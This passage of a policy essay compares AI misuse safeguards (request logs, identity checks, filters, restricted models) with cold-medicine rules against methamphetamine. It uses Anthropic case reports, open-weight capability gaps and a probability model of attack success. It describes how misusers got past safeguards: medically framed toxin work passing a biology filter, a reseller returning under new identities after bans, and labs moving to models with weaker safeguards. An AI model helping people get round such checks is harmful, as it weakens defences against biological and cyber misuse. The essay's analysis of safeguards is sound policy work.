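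But a log shows what a request is about more reliably than why someone made it. The dating-app messages looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange showed that the company was deceiving its users. Two other researchers worked on toxins in projects they described largely as medical, and Anthropic's biology filter let most of the work through because it targets known weapons. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it was concerned about, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concluded that filters cannot reliably identify intent in such technical work and that the strongest biological abilities belong in trusted access programmes.

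Misusers who state a harmful purpose are often the less skilled ones, as Anthropic also notes, so the advantage of a request log is greatest against people who might have failed anyway. The advantage also disappears if nobody keeps the log. Some customers of one reseller platform, for example, continued to reach Claude through services that retained no data.

AI companies are at a disadvantage because they don't meet their users in person. A smurf has to stand in front of a pharmacist and can visit only so many shops in a day. The Tennessee ring had more than 70 false IDs, while the first pool of accounts in the Alibaba case held nearly 5,000. But AI companies can see traces that pharmacies can't, such as payment details and the timing of requests. They can also make up for some of the disadvantage by asking for an ID and a live selfie. Anthropic does this when it suspects resale or use from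 an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail.

### Open-weight models and imported methamphetamine

Methamphetamine users gave up little when they switched from home-made to imported supply, which became purer and cheaper. An AI misuser who switches to an open-weight model may save money but usually gets a weaker model. How much weaker is uncertain because the gap depends on the test used.

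| Who measured the gap | What they compared | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models* | 17 public and private tests | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

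Results from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggest that the gap has narrowed, since it measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* used a newer model, GLM-5.3, and different tests. Epoch AI's overall figure covers January to May 2026. The private tests in *How far behind are open models* may be the better guide, because developers can train a model on public questions, which raises its score more than it improves the model's performance on new work.

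A lag of this size makes logging more useful for AI than for cold medicine, because each new ability stays behind the closed companies' checks for several months, while users could buy imported methamphetamine at once. CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. But the model is easier to misuse in some respects. CAISI found that its safeguards allow help with developing attacks and block fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models in the comparison.

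A misuser may not need to resort to an open-weight model. Zhipu, the Chinese laboratory also known as Z.ai, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. In the cost model, *S* is the price of the cheapest adequate alternative, so one company with a near-leading model and careless safeguards can undo much of what a more careful company achieves.

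Moving to a weaker model can still reduce harm. The scientist who spent weeks planning virus research did all of it with Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the filters on stronger ones blocked the subject. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. If the weaker model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2% and the stronger one would have raised it to 5%, the switch prevents most of the added danger, even though the number of misusers stays the same.

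The lag offers no protection where the most capable tools are already open. According to BISI's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 23% of the best biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open source, so about 14% of the best tools have high potential for misuse and are free to download. Only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguards. UK AISI warns that open-weight models can spread harmful abilities irreversibly. Drugs differ in this respect, because customs officers can still seize some of next year's methamphetamine.

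### When one success is enough

Each small methamphetamine laboratory did its own damage, so closing a third of them prevented roughly a third of the fires and contaminated homes. The damage from a deliberate pandemic would come mostly from the first success. What matters is the chance that anyone succeeds at all. If *N* people each make one independent attempt with probability *g* of success, that chance is

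1 − (1 − *g*)^*N*.

| Chance that each attempt succeeds | 20 attempts | 10 attempts | 2 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 64% | 40% | 10% |
| 20% | 99% | 89% | 36% |

Deterring half of all misusers would be a good result for cold medicine but a poor one for AI. If even one success is unlikely across all attempts, halving their number roughly halves the danger, so an average reduction is a reasonable guide. But if 20 attempts each have a 20% chance of success, halving their number only reduces the chance of at least one success from 99% to 89%.

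An average also doesn't show who gets past a check. Like the insiders in the biology example, these people may be the most capable. Two attempts that each have a 20% chance of success are far more dangerous than 20 attempts that each have a 0.1% chance, because the chance that at least one succeeds is 36% rather than 2%.

The scale of the harm also strengthens the case for imperfect checks. Cutting the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people from 2% to 1% prevents 10,000 deaths on average. A check that did this would justify more inconvenience than most restrictions on cold medicine could. But researchers learned which medicine restrictions worked by watching thousands of drug laboratories open and close. Nobody can refine biosecurity rules this way, because it would require waiting for several pandemics.

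### Why the comparison may be too pessimistic

Pharmacies were poorly placed to control methamphetamine because most of it came from large producers who did not need the medicine pharmacies sold. A leading AI company makes the product, sells it, records the requests and can cut off a customer at once. That makes it more like a major chemical supplier, and action against such suppliers has had large effects. According to Giommoni and colleagues, after Mexico closed a company that was diverting chemicals in 2007, past-month methamphetamine use in the United States fell by 45% and treatment admissions in Mexico fell by 56%.

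Anthropic's experience with restricted models also supports this. It has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the public. It also found neither model in the hacking, fraud and biology cases it described in September 2026.

Closing a supplier removes the product, whereas identity logging leaves it on sale to anyone who passes the check. Mythos also has far fewer users than ordinary Claude models, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so an absence of known misuse is weak evidence that the vetting worked. Giommoni's team wants researchers to confirm the most striking drug results in other countries. The comparison with a chemical supplier still works well for abilities that only a few closed models have, but it gets weaker as open-weight models catch up.

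### Why the comparison may be too optimistic

The rules on cold medicine had advantages that AI companies lack. Buyers had to appear in person, methamphetamine makers had to keep buying, and local police could search a house or arrest someone. Even so, the rules had no demonstrated effect on methamphetamine use. An AI company that can only close accounts, often those of people in other countries, might achieve less.

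One case supports this view. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a reseller platform that served dozens of life scientists, and worked with partners to shut down its network. The operator returned within days and was using accounts under new identities within weeks. The platform also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

The operator's return shows how easy ordinary accounts are to replace. It is weaker evidence about verified accounts, because most people can open a Claude account without showing an ID. If one passport could open only one account, the operator would have needed another willing person or a stolen or fake document after every ban. Nobody has published a test of how much that would slow such a business.

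The objection also applies more to some misusers than to others. A foreign laboratory or a professional reseller has money, staff and little to fear from the police. A person acting alone in a country where police can obtain the records has none of those advantages, and may not know how to find a reseller or run a large model privately. Cold medicine rules probably discouraged some people from making methamphetamine at home, even though traffickers continued, and identity checks could likewise discourage some people who would misuse AI alone.
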